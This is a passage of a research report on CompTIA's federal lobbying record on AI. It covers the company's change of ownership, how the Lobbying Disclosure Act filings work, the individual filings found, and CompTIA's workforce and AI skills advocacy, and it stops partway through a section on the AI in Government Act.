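# CompTIA's federal lobbying on AI in the United States

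## What CompTIA is and how federal lobbying is disclosed

CompTIA, short for the Computing Technology Industry Association, is a US company that trains information technology (IT) workers and sells the exams that certify them. Its certifications, such as A+ for support technicians and Security+ for security staff, are vendor-neutral, meaning they are not tied to one company's products. The private equity firms H.I.G. Capital and Thoma Bravo own the company. Until January 2025, the name belonged to a nonprofit trade association that had long lobbied in Washington.

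CompTIA often speaks publicly about AI and the skills workers will need for it, but the disclosed record of its federal lobbying on AI since 2023 is thin. Business of Tech's *CompTIA ends their state and federal lobbying efforts* (2020) reproduces an August 2020 email in which the association told members it was ending state and federal lobbying on their behalf. The record needs careful reading because the name CompTIA has changed hands and federal disclosure law covers only part of what most people would call lobbying.

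### From dealers' association to private company

The organization began in 1982 as the Association of Better Computer Dealers and became the Computing Technology Industry Association in 1990. In May 2014 it bought TechAmerica, a trade group formed in 2009 when several technology associations merged. TechAmerica became its public policy unit. From then on, the same nonprofit sold exams, served IT companies as members and represented the industry to government.

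Exams and training paid for the rest. Tracy Pound, a board member, put revenue at $250 million by 2024, according to CRN's *GTIA Puts Members At The Center Of Its Future*. The association's tax return for that year shows $216.9 million, according to Siviq's *The Computing Technology Industry Assoc Inc*. Dues could have supplied very little of either sum. In MSP Success' interview *New Name, Same Mission* (2025), MJ Shoer, the association's chief community officer, said membership cost a managed service provider (a firm that runs IT systems for other businesses) $450 a year. At that rate, the 2,000 or so member companies would bring in about $1 million a year, though vendors pay somewhat more. Shoer also recalled that Todd Thibodeaux, then chief executive, had expected the certification business and the trade association to conflict over where to invest.

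On November 4, 2024, H.I.G. Capital (2024) announced that it and Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy the CompTIA brand and the certification and training business. CompTIA would become a for-profit company, and the membership body, a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, would separate from it. "The association itself is not being sold," Thibodeaux said two days later in CompTIA's *Sale of certification business allows greater focus on IT channel membership* (2024). The sale was complete by January 9, 2025, when the association announced its new name, the Global Technology Industry Association, or GTIA (2025). The parties did not disclose the price, which Ehart (2025) called "undoubtedly huge" in *Sale of CompTIA brand creates big endowment for GTIA*.

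GTIA kept the members, board, events, market research, cybersecurity trustmark for companies, and center for sharing information about cyber threats. An endowment from the sale now covers its operating costs. Shoer told MSP Success that GTIA cannot create a technical certification for individuals that would compete with Network+ or Security+, and that CompTIA cannot create a course on how to run a managed service provider.

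CompTIA, GTIA and the buyers each described the division of the business in their announcements, but none said which side kept the lobbying and public policy work, and the question remains open. The best evidence, though weak, is the 2024 tax return that GTIA signed in November 2025. The mission statement in Siviq's copy of the return still includes "public policy advocacy," but the return covers a year that ended before the sale closed.

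GTIA files under the old association's tax number and gives 1982 as its year of formation, so it is legally the old CompTIA under a new name. The company now called CompTIA is the business that the investors bought. Lobbying registrations and policy statements issued under the name CompTIA before January 2025 came from a nonprofit that represented IT firms and sold exams. Later ones come from a private company that earns its money from training and certification. Both might call for more federal funding for AI training, but the private company has no members to represent and has a more direct commercial interest in that funding.

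A search of the lobbying database therefore needs to cover CompTIA, its full name, TechAmerica and GTIA, and exclude the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a separate trade group with a similar name.

### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires lobbyists above certain thresholds to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House and file quarterly reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the two offices apply the law.

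Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact," and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on "lobbying activities" over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official on the client's behalf about a subject that the Act lists. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, White House staff and senior political appointees. Lobbying activities include contacts and the research and planning behind them.

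A person must meet both conditions to count as a lobbyist. In the guidance's example, one lawyer at a firm contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of their time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

Lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists must register only if the money involved exceeds a quarterly threshold. Since January 1, 2025, a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organization that employs its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For 2023 and 2024 the thresholds were $3,000 and $14,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms*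 (2025). These thresholds are low for an organization of CompTIA's size. The in-house figure includes support staff's time and fees to outside firms, so an association that spends $10,000 on its own employees' lobbying and $7,000 on a hired firm in a quarter has to register.

Registration is due within 45 days after a lobbyist is hired to make contacts or makes a second contact, whichever comes first. The registrant is whoever files, and the client is the party the lobbying is for. An organization with in-house lobbyists is its own client, so CompTIA could appear in the database as a registrant, as the client of an outside firm, or as both.

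Each legal entity assesses its own activity, and the one that employs the lobbyist normally has to file. If staff employed by Thoma Bravo, CompTIA's owner, lobbied on a training bill, the filing would ordinarily be in Thoma Bravo's name. CompTIA would have to list Thoma Bravo as an affiliated organization only if Thoma Bravo put more than $5,000 a quarter into CompTIA's lobbying and took an active part in directing it.

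### What the forms contain

The LD-1 is the registration. It identifies the registrant, the client, each lobbyist, and the issues they expect to work on. It must also list any senior government posts a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, certain criminal convictions, affiliated organizations, and foreign entities with a large stake in the client. An LD-1 is evidence of what a client planned to lobby on, which may differ from what the lobbyists went on to do.

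The LD-2 is the quarterly report, due 20 days after the quarter ends. For each general subject, the filer enters a three-letter issue code, such as CPI for the computer industry or LBR for labor, and describes the specific issues, including any bill numbers. Under the guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, because a reader should be able to understand the issue from the report itself. Under each code, the filer also lists the active lobbyists and the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. A registrant must file every quarter until it formally terminates its registration, and if it did no lobbying in a quarter, it ticks a box for no activity. A registration with no reports after it therefore points to a termination or a missed filing.

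Each filing gives lobbying money as one approximate total. Filers tick a box if the amount is below $5,000. Otherwise, they make a good-faith estimate and round it to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 in fees and a firm with $14,000 both report $10,000. Adding up filings can count the same money twice, because an organization with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

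A *Lobbying Report* in the U.S. Senate's database (2025) shows what disclosed AI lobbying looks like when a large technology company does it. The registrant is probably IBM, going by the signature of Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive. The date of signing, January 21, 2025, points to the fourth quarter of 2024. The company reported work under nine issue codes, and AI comes up by name in five of them:

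| Issue code | AI matter in the report | Contacts listed |
|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | Four AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act; AI and the workforce; federal agencies' use of AI; the 2023 executive order on AI | Both houses of Congress and seven executive bodies, among them the White House Office |
| BUD (budget) | Funding for the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource | Both houses |
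| DEF (defense) | AI provisions in the annual defense authorization bills | Both houses |
| EDU (education) | AI and the future of work, beside bills on job training and skills-based hiring | Both houses |
| GOV (government) | Federal adoption of AI; the PREPARED for AI Act, on how agencies evaluate and buy AI | Both houses |

Eleven lobbyists appear under the CPI code alone. Readers might look first under the labor code for lobbying on AI and jobs, but the entries there concern the Equality Act, paid leave and antitrust, not AI. Searching for AI lobbying by issue code would fail in the same way for any filer, including CompTIA, so it is more useful to search the descriptions of specific issues.

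### What disclosure leaves out

Even this detailed report does not show whether the company supported or opposed any of the four AI bills listed under CPI, because the LDA requires filers to identify the issues they lobby on but not their positions. Readers also cannot work out how much the company spent on AI lobbying, because the report gives a single total for all issues, including foreign tax credits and tariffs. The CPI entry groups AI with encryption, quantum computing and software security, so readers cannot tell which of the seven executive bodies the company lobbied on AI.

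Much of what a trade group or training company does to influence policy is not a lobbying contact. The Act excludes speeches, articles and other material for the general public, testimony before a congressional committee, and written comments filed in a public proceeding, a category that includes most responses to an agency's request for comment. Press releases and reports on AI skills are also excluded. However, such work counts as lobbying activity under U.S. House of Representatives guidance when it supports a contact, as when staff write a paper for meetings on Capitol Hill.

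Another gap in disclosure affects federal purchasing. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the permanent civil service, are generally not covered officials. A vendor could therefore discuss AI training requirements with a career official who runs a department's workforce programs without making a lobbying contact. Technical communications that an existing federal contract requires are also not lobbying contacts, but an attempt to win a new contract from a covered official is.

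The LDA's definitions exclude lobbying of state governments, so work for or against a state AI bill would not normally appear in federal reports. Companies and trade associations may instead choose to report expenses under tax-code definitions, which include state and grass-roots lobbying. Their reports then combine that spending with federal lobbying in one quarterly total, with no breakdown.

Organizations below the thresholds do not have to file. An executive who meets members of Congress a few times a year and spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not trigger registration if nobody else in the organization qualifies as a lobbyist. Assuming CompTIA follows the law, the absence of an AI filing is good evidence against a sustained, staffed lobbying campaign on AI, but much weaker evidence against occasional meetings.

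That assumption is hard to check from outside. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits compliance for Congress, reviewed 101 quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports and all their issue codes for 87 percent. But the law does not require GAO to look for organizations that failed to register, or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying.

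## What the lobbying records show

A quarterly report from 2015 and a registration from December 2022 list CompTIA as the client, and neither mentions AI. A search found none of the quarterly reports that should have followed the registration. The 2015 report shows what CompTIA paid lobbyists to work on, and one of those lobbyists later signed the 2022 registration.

### Tax, cybersecurity and apprenticeships before 2020

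CompTIA hired outside lobbyists under several names, sometimes at the same time. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, groups federal filings by engagement and lists the bills, lobbyists and government bodies that appear in each group. ProPublica's *Lobbying by COMPTIA* lists only one bill, a 2008 health IT measure, which is the oldest in any of the groups.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Member Services, LLC* has the longest list, with 33 bills from 2011 to 2020, counting House and Senate versions separately. Several would have limited what states could tax, including the Digital Goods and Services Tax Fairness Act, which covered downloads, and the Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act, which covered internet access. Others deal with patent lawsuits, startups, data breaches and sharing information about cyberattacks. The later bills include measures on 5G network security and on technology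 apprenticeships, such as the CHANCE in TECH Act and the Cyber Ready Workforce Act.

CompTIA's certification business had its own lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Certifications, LLC* mainly lists bills about cybersecurity and its workforce, such as Defense Department scholarships, an assessment of the federal cybersecurity workforce, and the VET TEC Act, on technology training for veterans. Over the years, these lobbyists contacted about 30 departments and agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management, the General Services Administration (which buys goods and services for other agencies), NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That range makes sense because the company sells exams for IT staff, and every agency employs IT staff.

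ML Strategies (2015), a Washington lobbying firm, reported $40,000 in income from CompTIA Certifications, LLC for the second quarter of 2015. Five lobbyists worked on federal IT, the federal IT and cybersecurity workforce, and the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2016, all under the CPI (computer industry) code. They contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, the wider Executive Office of the President, and the Departments of Homeland Security, State and the Treasury.

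ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA* lists another engagement, dating from around 2017. It again covered the CHANCE in TECH Act, along with defense spending for 2018 and a bill to reauthorize the Department of Homeland Security.

No bill title on these lists refers to AI. Titles are weak evidence, though, because ProPublica's lists leave out filers' own descriptions of their issues. A few entries also look like clerical errors, such as a Medicare drug bill for US territories among the certification company's cybersecurity bills.

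### The 2020 withdrawal

CompTIA was still adding policy staff in July 2019, when it announced that Savannah Schaefer had joined its "growing advocacy team" to work on cybersecurity, supply chain security and other technology and telecom issues (CompTIA, 2019). Its retreat began on February 3, 2020, when it "permanently stepped back" from lobbying on right-to-repair bills, which would make manufacturers give owners and independent shops access to parts and repair information. Business of Tech, a news outlet for managed service providers, had criticized CompTIA's earlier stance on the issue.

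In the August 2020 email, CompTIA went much further and ended lobbying for "our public policy members." It said it would put the resources into diversity, inclusion and equal opportunity in the technology workforce, and would keep "an outsourced capacity" for major legislative and regulatory issues facing managed service providers.

That wording did not rule out more lobbying. An outside firm hired for the outsourced work might have to register. In the passage that Business of Tech reproduced, CompTIA also did not mention lobbying for the certification business, which had used separate lobbyists.

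CompTIA also continued writing to Congress in 2021. On February 19, it announced that it had joined other trade associations in asking congressional leaders for dedicated cybersecurity money in any new COVID relief bill (CompTIA, 2021). On July 16, it asked the Senate for cybersecurity funding in the infrastructure package, according to another release (CompTIA, 2021). Letters to members of Congress about legislation are ordinarily lobbying contacts, but two letters in five months would not by themselves require anyone to register.

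### An unconfirmed report from late 2020

A quarterly report in the U.S. Senate database may document the outsourced lobbying. The online copy lacks the firm's name, the client's name and the dollar amount. Emily Winchatz signed it on January 20, 2021, the due date for fourth-quarter 2020 reports.

The report has entries under four issue codes, and none of them mentions AI:

- **CPI (computer industry):** cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain security.
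- **LBR (labor):** science and technology education and apprenticeships, including the CHANCE in TECH Act and the Cyber Ready Workforce Act, and workforce issues related to COVID-19.
- **TRD (trade):** tariffs on products from China, export controls and digital taxes.
- **TEC (telecommunications):** supply chain security.

Charles Cooper, a former chief of staff to Representative Adam Putnam, worked on all four. Charlie Moskowitz, a former Democratic counsel on the Senate's homeland security committee, is listed only under the first.

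Signal Group Consulting, LLC filed the report. The report's Senate ID is 73271-1005748, and 73271 is the firm's registrant number. Signal Group Consulting (2023), a report for a different client, lists the same number and K Street address. The second half of the ID should correspond to the client, but none of the records found link 1005748 to a name.

The evidence that the client was CompTIA Member Services is strong but circumstantial. ProPublica lists Cooper and Moskowitz among CompTIA Member Services' lobbyists, and its list of the organization's bills includes all four bill numbers in the labor entry. Three more of those lobbyists also worked for Signal Group. Signal Group Consulting (2020) named Emily Rollman in its registration for Colorado Mesa University, and the firm's 2017 *Lobbying Registration* for an association of weather observers names Robert Chamberlin and Samuel Whitehorn.

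Signal Group therefore almost certainly lobbied for CompTIA Member Services at some point, but it could have filed this report for another technology client interested in the same bills. The report should not count as a CompTIA filing until someone finds the client's name.

If the client was CompTIA, the report does not fit well with the August email. Tariffs, export controls and digital taxes mainly concern companies that make technology or sell it across borders, and matter less to the managed service providers for whom CompTIA had said it would keep some capacity. Signal Group may have been finishing a contract.

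### The Brumidi Group registration

Cooper appears again two years later at another firm, Brumidi Group. He signed its *Lobbying Registration* on December 16, 2022, effective December 15. The LD-1 lists CompTIA, Inc., of Downers Grove, Illinois, as the client. It is the latest filing found with CompTIA as the client.

Brumidi Group chose two issue codes, CPI (computer industry) and TRD (trade), and described the work only as "Issues relating to trade and cyber security." It listed two lobbyists, Cooper and Pooja Patel. Cooper's entry includes several earlier jobs with House Republicans, while Patel's includes no government jobs. The firm listed no affiliated organizations or foreign entities.

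A description this short could cover some AI matters. Trade might include export controls on AI chips, which the US government had tightened two months earlier, and cybersecurity might include attacks that use AI. The form contains no other sign of lobbying on AI. Cooper had already lobbied for CompTIA Member Services, whose bills included several on cybersecurity, and the simplest reading is that he continued similar work for a client he knew.

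If CompTIA had asked Brumidi Group to take up AI in 2023, the change would have appeared in the quarterly reports (LD-2s) instead.

### The search for reports since 2023

If the engagement had continued, Brumidi Group would have had to file 15 reports for the period from the start of 2023 through the third quarter of 2026. If it ended, the firm should have filed a termination.

A search of indexed pages from the federal disclosure databases for 2023 through 2026 found neither. It used the names CompTIA, CompTIA Member Services and Brumidi Group. The search may have missed reports because it did not query the live database, which would be the decisive check, or cover GTIA, the renamed association. The GTIA gap matters most from January 2025, when any lobbying the association kept would probably have moved to the new name.

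Brumidi Group filed reports for other clients in these years. It reported $30,000 from the American Phytopathological Society, an organization of plant disease scientists, for the third quarter of 2023 (Brumidi Group, 2023) and $10,000 for the first quarter of 2025 (Brumidi Group, 2025). It also reported $30,000 from National Industries for the Blind for the second quarter of 2026 (Brumidi Group, 2026). A firm still reporting for other clients is unlikely to have neglected its CompTIA filings for almost four years. More probably, the engagement ended early or the search index does not include the reports.

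The registrations for these two clients have the same effective date as CompTIA's, December 15, 2022. This suggests that the timing reflects the firm registering several clients at once, perhaps when it opened, rather than a new decision by CompTIA to return to lobbying.

CompTIA also has its own registrant entry in the U.S. Senate database, under the name Computing Technology Industry Association and an address on 4th Street NE in Washington. The entry last changed on December 6, 2023. No quarterly deadline falls near that date, so the change may have been only a new address or contact. It is not evidence that the association filed a report.

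| Period | Registrant | Client | Amount | Issues | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2015 | ML Strategies | CompTIA Certifications, LLC | $40,000 | Federal IT; federal IT and cybersecurity workforce; defense authorization | No |
| Fourth quarter 2020 | Signal Group Consulting | Not confirmed | Missing from the online copy | Cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, apprenticeships, tariffs, export controls, digital taxes | No |
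| December 2022 (registration) | Brumidi Group | CompTIA, Inc. | Not applicable | Trade and cybersecurity | No |
| First quarter 2023 to third quarter 2026 | No report found | – | – | – | – |

### The growth of AI lobbying elsewhere

Disclosed lobbying on AI grew quickly in the years for which no CompTIA report has been found. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 lobbyists who reported work on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, based on a total from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. The number was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024.

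Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying data for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, and a few related terms such as "facial recognition." About 90 percent of the lobbyists they counted for 2025 matched the search for AI itself. They searched the free-text descriptions because the LDA has no issue code for AI.

The count of lobbyists shows how widely AI appears in lobbying reports, but it is a poor measure of effort, because a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one quarter counts the same as one who worked on little else all year. Counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client comes closer to measuring the volume of activity. Those pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, when each lobbyist had about 1.7 AI clients on average.

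A keyword search also misses lobbying that filers describe in general terms. Tanglis and O'Grady cite "energy infrastructure," which may mean data centers. Their search would also have missed Brumidi Group's line about trade and cybersecurity, whatever Cooper and Patel went on to discuss.

Public Citizen wants Congress to regulate AI and reject blanket preemption of state laws, and in its report it blames the surge in lobbyists for holding up federal regulation. The numbers do not depend on that argument, but they cannot be used to prove it, because lobbying filings do not disclose which side a client took.

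More than 1,000 clients reported lobbying on AI issues in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. Of the 2025 clients, 200 were software and services companies. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, had 45 lobbyists on AI issues. CompTIA does not appear in the published ranking of the largest clients, but that ranking only includes clients with at least 28 lobbyists, and CompTIA's 2022 registration listed two.

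In 2022, when 11 percent of federal lobbyists reported AI issues, a technology group could easily register without mentioning AI. That omission would have been more surprising by 2025. If CompTIA or GTIA kept using lobbyists after 2022, their quarterly reports are the most likely place to find mentions of AI. Searching the live database under both names would show whether those reports exist.

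## AI skills and workforce policy

CompTIA has asked Congress to support technology training, but the requests found date from the late 2010s and concern apprenticeships, not AI. In 2025 CompTIA praised a new tax break for credentials after Congress had passed it. Its 2026 work on AI skills consists of surveys, courses and a project to define new job skills. This work includes advice to employers, but a search found no request to government in any of it.

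### The apprenticeship bills

CompTIA campaigned publicly for the CHANCE in TECH Act, one of the bills in its lobbying records. In November 2017, it and nine other technology associations urged congressional leaders of both parties to pass the bill, according to CompTIA's *10 Leading Tech Associations Press Congress* (2017). The associations said that more than 600,000 technology jobs had gone unfilled in late 2016, largely because of a skills gap. The next year, CompTIA opened its fly-in, which brings members to Washington, with a working lunch on the bill (CompTIA, 2018).

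The bill addressed the difficulty of setting up a registered apprenticeship, a job with formal training in a program approved by the Labor Department or a state agency. One speaker at the fly-in said employers had to agree on the skills to teach, document them and work through the registration system, which was too much for some small and medium-sized companies. Under a later version, the U.S. Senate's *Championing Apprenticeships for New Careers and Employees in Technology Act* (2021), the Labor Department would have hired "industry intermediaries" to encourage companies to start apprenticeships, find and train applicants, and track their progress. The Education Department could also have given awards to high schools and community colleges that taught technology skills well. The bill authorized whatever sums were necessary, without setting an amount.

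Industry associations and training providers both qualified as intermediaries, so CompTIA could have applied for a contract itself. It had relevant experience, because the Labor Department had chosen CompTIA and a partner, Maher & Maher, to promote registered apprenticeships in technology, according to CompTIA's *National apprenticeship guideline standards for key tech job roles approved*. The bill did not require apprentices to earn any particular certification. But in its account of the fly-in, CompTIA listed an industry-recognized credential among the features of a registered apprenticeship, so more apprenticeships would probably have led to more exams.

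CompTIA and the New Mexico Tech Council, an association of about 150 businesses, were both behind the bill. In its *CHANCE in Tech Act Fact Sheet*, Sen. Martin Heinrich's office credited the council as a partner in designing the bill and a New Mexico apprenticeship program as the inspiration.

The Cyber Ready Workforce Act is tied more directly to CompTIA's products. When Representative Jacky Rosen and three colleagues introduced it in September 2018, CompTIA (2018) applauded them and said the bill would help the industry train cybersecurity staff. Rosen, now a senator, introduced the latest version in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Ready Workforce Act* (2026) would have the Labor Department award competitive grants to organizations that help set up cybersecurity apprenticeships. Grantees would have to spend at least 85 percent of the money setting up the programs and supporting apprentices,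 including registration, curricula, course materials and childcare. They could spend the rest on outreach.

Each program would have to include certifications. The bill's list of acceptable ones begins with three from CompTIA (Network+, A+ and Security+), but it also includes competitors' exams and ends with any "other industry-recognized certification in cybersecurity."

The list is poor evidence of recent lobbying, though, because the sponsors probably copied it from older versions. The same three exams appear in the 2019 version (U.S. Senate, 2019) and in the one introduced in the previous Congress. The 2026 list still includes a Windows 10 technician certification, although Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

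CompTIA is also not among the supporters the sponsors quoted. *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Expand Cybersecurity Apprenticeships* (2026), from Rep. Susie Lee's office, quotes only the four lawmakers. *Rosen, Blackburn, Lee, Fitzpatrick Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, from Sen. Jacky Rosen's office, covers an earlier introduction and includes endorsements from several outside groups. One is ISACA, a professional association with a certification on the same list. The 2026 bill does not mention AI.

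### The 529 change

A 529 plan is a state-sponsored savings account for education. Investments in it grow untaxed, and savers owe no federal tax on withdrawals that pay for approved expenses. Before July 2025, these included college, registered apprenticeships and some school costs, as the Tomorrow's Workforce Coalition explained in a letter to Congress. Anyone who used the money for a certification exam outside an approved program generally owed income tax and a 10 percent penalty on the investment growth.

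The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, lets people use 529 education savings tax-free for job training and credentials that meet certain standards. The benefit for a single exam is small. Someone who withdraws $400 for an exam fee, half of it investment growth, and pays income tax at 12 percent would save $24 in tax and avoid a $20 penalty, which together are about a tenth of the fee. The savings are larger for long, expensive courses, but people without 529 savings to draw on get no benefit.

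CompTIA (2025) welcomed the change on July 9. Todd Thibodeaux, its chief executive, called it "an important step" for families who could not afford higher education. Katie Hoenicke, who runs product development, was pleased that the law recognized accreditation by the American National Standards Institute, which CompTIA's certifications hold. CompTIA also promised its training partners a reference guide, a webinar and a marketing toolkit aimed at parents and students.

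The statement shows that CompTIA liked the law and expected to use it, but not that CompTIA lobbied for it. Thibodeaux thanked "the many contributors on both sides of the aisle" and did not claim a part in the campaign. The statement also does not mention AI. The tax break applies to credentials in many fields, so an AI credential would have to meet the same standards as one in plumbing or accounting.

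Certification bodies had campaigned for the change for years, largely through the Professional Certification Coalition. LeadingAge Ohio, an association of aging-services providers, says the American Society of Association Executives (ASAE) and the Institute for Credentialing Excellence lead this group of nearly 100 organizations. It credits the coalition with helping win more than 160 congressional cosponsors for the original bill, the Freedom to Invest in Tomorrow's Workforce Act.

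The House Ways and Means Committee approved the measure in July 2024. That October, in *Support 529 Plan Expansion to Include Postsecondary Credentials in Next Tax Package*, the Professional Certification Coalition (2024) asked the committee's leaders to include it in the tax bill they were drafting. The Tomorrow's Workforce Coalition, a much larger alliance, pressed for the same thing in 2025. It had more than 900 member organizations by March, according to ASAE's *Tomorrow's Workforce Coalition Surpasses 900 Member Organizations* (2025).

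A search found no document that confirms or rules out CompTIA's membership in the Professional Certification Coalition. CompTIA in its present form is less likely to belong to the larger alliance, because CFP Board's *Tomorrow's Workforce Coalition* describes the members as nonprofits and CompTIA has been a for-profit company since January 2025. Before then, the association could have joined either group.

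A coalition's filings have to name only the members that help fund and direct its lobbying. CompTIA could therefore have supported the 529 campaign as a coalition member without that support appearing in the disclosure database.

### Surveys, courses and the AI agents project

CompTIA's first AI Skills Tracker, its main survey on AI skills in 2026, covered more than 1,000 business and technology leaders in June. In CompTIA's *Survey of business and tech leaders reveals persistent gap*, 80 percent of respondents reported using AI tools several times a month, but only 29 percent reported high familiarity with AI. More than six in ten relied on general social tools to learn about it. Among people actively building their job skills, 47 percent reported high familiarity.

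Seth Robinson, CompTIA's vice president of research, took the last figure as a sign that structured learning is important. But people who are keen on AI are more likely both to study it and to feel familiar with it, so the survey cannot show that training increased familiarity. Respondents also rated their own familiarity rather than taking a test. CompTIA presents the results as findings about workers, although it surveyed leaders, whose habits may differ.

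Respondents' two main difficulties in building AI skills were too little time for training and uncertainty about which skills mattered. A well-designed credential could help with the uncertainty but would do little about the lack of time, which depends more on employers.

Employers sought some AI skill in more than 275,000 active US job postings in January 2026, according to CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI revealed* (2026). That total includes both specialist jobs, such as AI engineer, and jobs that only require someone to use AI tools well, so it is a poor guide to how much training the typical applicant would need.

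Employers appear to want basic AI knowledge first. In CompTIA's *Workforce and Learning Trends 2026*, 41 percent chose it as an area to address. Data analysis, awareness of AI-related threats and the use of AI to extend existing skills each drew 40 percent. In its release on the report, CompTIA said a net 83 percent of human resources professionals and IT leaders considered better skills imperative for their organizations, while 34 percent of companies claimed to have a formal organization-wide program.

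On October 22, CompTIA (2026) announced a project to define the skills workers need to manage AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It argued that agents were moving quickly into company operations and that someone would have to manage them responsibly. *Workforce and Learning Trends 2026* had already noted that companies were still debating what creating and managing agents involves. In *Take the next step in AI skills building*, CompTIA also introduced a course for staff with little or no technical background.

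CompTIA's agents project may lead to an exam, since defining the skills for a job is often an early step toward one. ISC2, the nonprofit behind the CISSP security certification, for example, is planning a credential in AI security and set aside five months to define its scope with people who work in the field, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026).

CompTIA might also affect policy without lobbying. Under the Cyber Ready Workforce Act, grantees would build their courses around a published federal list of cybersecurity roles and tasks. A future AI training bill could use an industry list in the same way, and CompTIA's would be an obvious candidate. No evidence was found that CompTIA has proposed this.

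### The commercial interest

CompTIA sells the exams that these policies would help people pay for, and it often uses its research to promote those exams. In a May article, CompTIA (2024) described skill gaps in AI, cybersecurity and software, then urged companies to "invest in certification programs" and recommended its own. In the survey behind the article, 59 percent of organizations used training to close skill gaps and 41 percent certified their employees. ITPro's *CompTIA launches AI Essentials training to bridge workforce skills gap* reported that CompTIA made a similar case for its AI Essentials course, citing a lack of formal training at work.

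An independent exam gives employers some evidence of what an applicant knows, which they cannot easily check themselves. It also gives workers a credential they can take to their next job, which in-house training often does not. This matters most to people without degrees. According to CompTIA's July 2025 statement, 86 percent of job openings for network support specialists and 75 percent of those for tech support specialists did not specify a four-year degree. Herbert (2019), testifying to a House committee for CompTIA, said its exams measure more than "book knowledge" because they include performance-based tests.

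Most of the evidence found for this case comes from CompTIA, and much of it measures opinion. In the July 2025 statement, CompTIA said that a net 97 percent of HR executives recognized the importance of validating skills through industry certifications. *AI skills enhancement is a high priority for active job seekers* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of nearly 2,300 US adults, conducted for CompTIA, in which job seekers named a technical certification as their top strategy for getting into a technology career. None of these surveys tests whether certified workers go on to earn more or perform better than similar workers without the certificate, which would be more useful evidence for justifying a subsidy.

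An independent survey suggests that AI credentials play a smaller role, at least in hiring graduates. Drexel LeBow's *Early Career Skills Outlook* (2026) drew on responses from 647 employers between August and October 2025. Employers typically expected to develop recruits' technical and AI skills after hiring them, and did not use those skills as a main criterion for selection. They judged candidates mostly by internships and similar placements. The survey covers college hiring, so it may not apply to support technicians without degrees, who are closer to CompTIA's traditional market. Its findings are compatible with demand for on-the-job AI training, which CompTIA also sells, but they weaken the case for spending public money on AI certificates as a way into a first job.

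### The search for requests since 2023

A search found no letters to Congress, testimony or agency comments from CompTIA on AI training since 2023. The latest letter to Congress it found that mentions AI is from June 2022, when CompTIA (2022) backed parts of the annual defense bill, including a measure on AI for national security that was not a training program.

CompTIA came closer to workforce policy in two later announcements, but it made no request in either. In January 2024, it pledged to support the White House's cyber workforce strategy by expanding its cybersecurity trustmark for companies and providing education materials for middle school students (CompTIA, 2024). In 2026, it offered free AI courses to high school teachers (CompTIA, *Free AI training and credentials available to high school teachers*, 2026).

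The U.S. House of Representatives' *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* (2025) would fund education in emerging technologies and support training for workers in the industries AI affects most. Another bill, A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026, would renew the main federal job training law. No CompTIA position on either bill was found.

Another organization that sells professional certifications, probably the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), has been more active. A quarterly report in the U.S. Senate database, signed on July 17, 2026, lists both bills, along with one on AI standards in education and several on apprenticeships. The address and the signature of SHRM executive Emily Dickens suggest that SHRM filed it. SHRM also sent a House subcommittee a written statement on building an AI-ready workforce.

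CompTIA may have done something similar that is hard to find. Private meetings leave no public record unless they trigger registration, and a web search can easily miss a comment filed among thousands in an agency's docket. The places to check are the dockets and hearing records.

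## Federal use of AI and the preemption of state AI laws

CompTIA endorsed a bill on federal use of AI in 2018 and a federal framework for managing AI risks in 2020, when it was still a nonprofit trade association. Three web searches found no statement from CompTIA or GTIA, the renamed association, about federal law preempting (overriding) state AI laws. The closest position in CompTIA's record is its 2015 support for preempting state data breach laws.

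### The AI in Government Act

Four senators introduced the AI in Government Act in September 2018 to encourage federal agencies to use AI more widely. CompTIA (2018) supported the bill in a statement by Elizabeth Hyman, who ran its public advocacy. Hyman expected the bill's call for an AI strategy to spur agencies to explore the technology, and she liked that the bill brought industry and government together. She did not mention training or certification. At the time, CompTIA represented IT companies of all sizes, and those that sold to the government stood to gain if agencies bought more AI.

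That bill did not pass, and the same senators introduced a new version in May 2019. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) explains what it required:

- The General Services Administration (GSA) would run an AI Center of Excellence to advise agencies on buying and using AI, and to bring officials together with companies and researchers.
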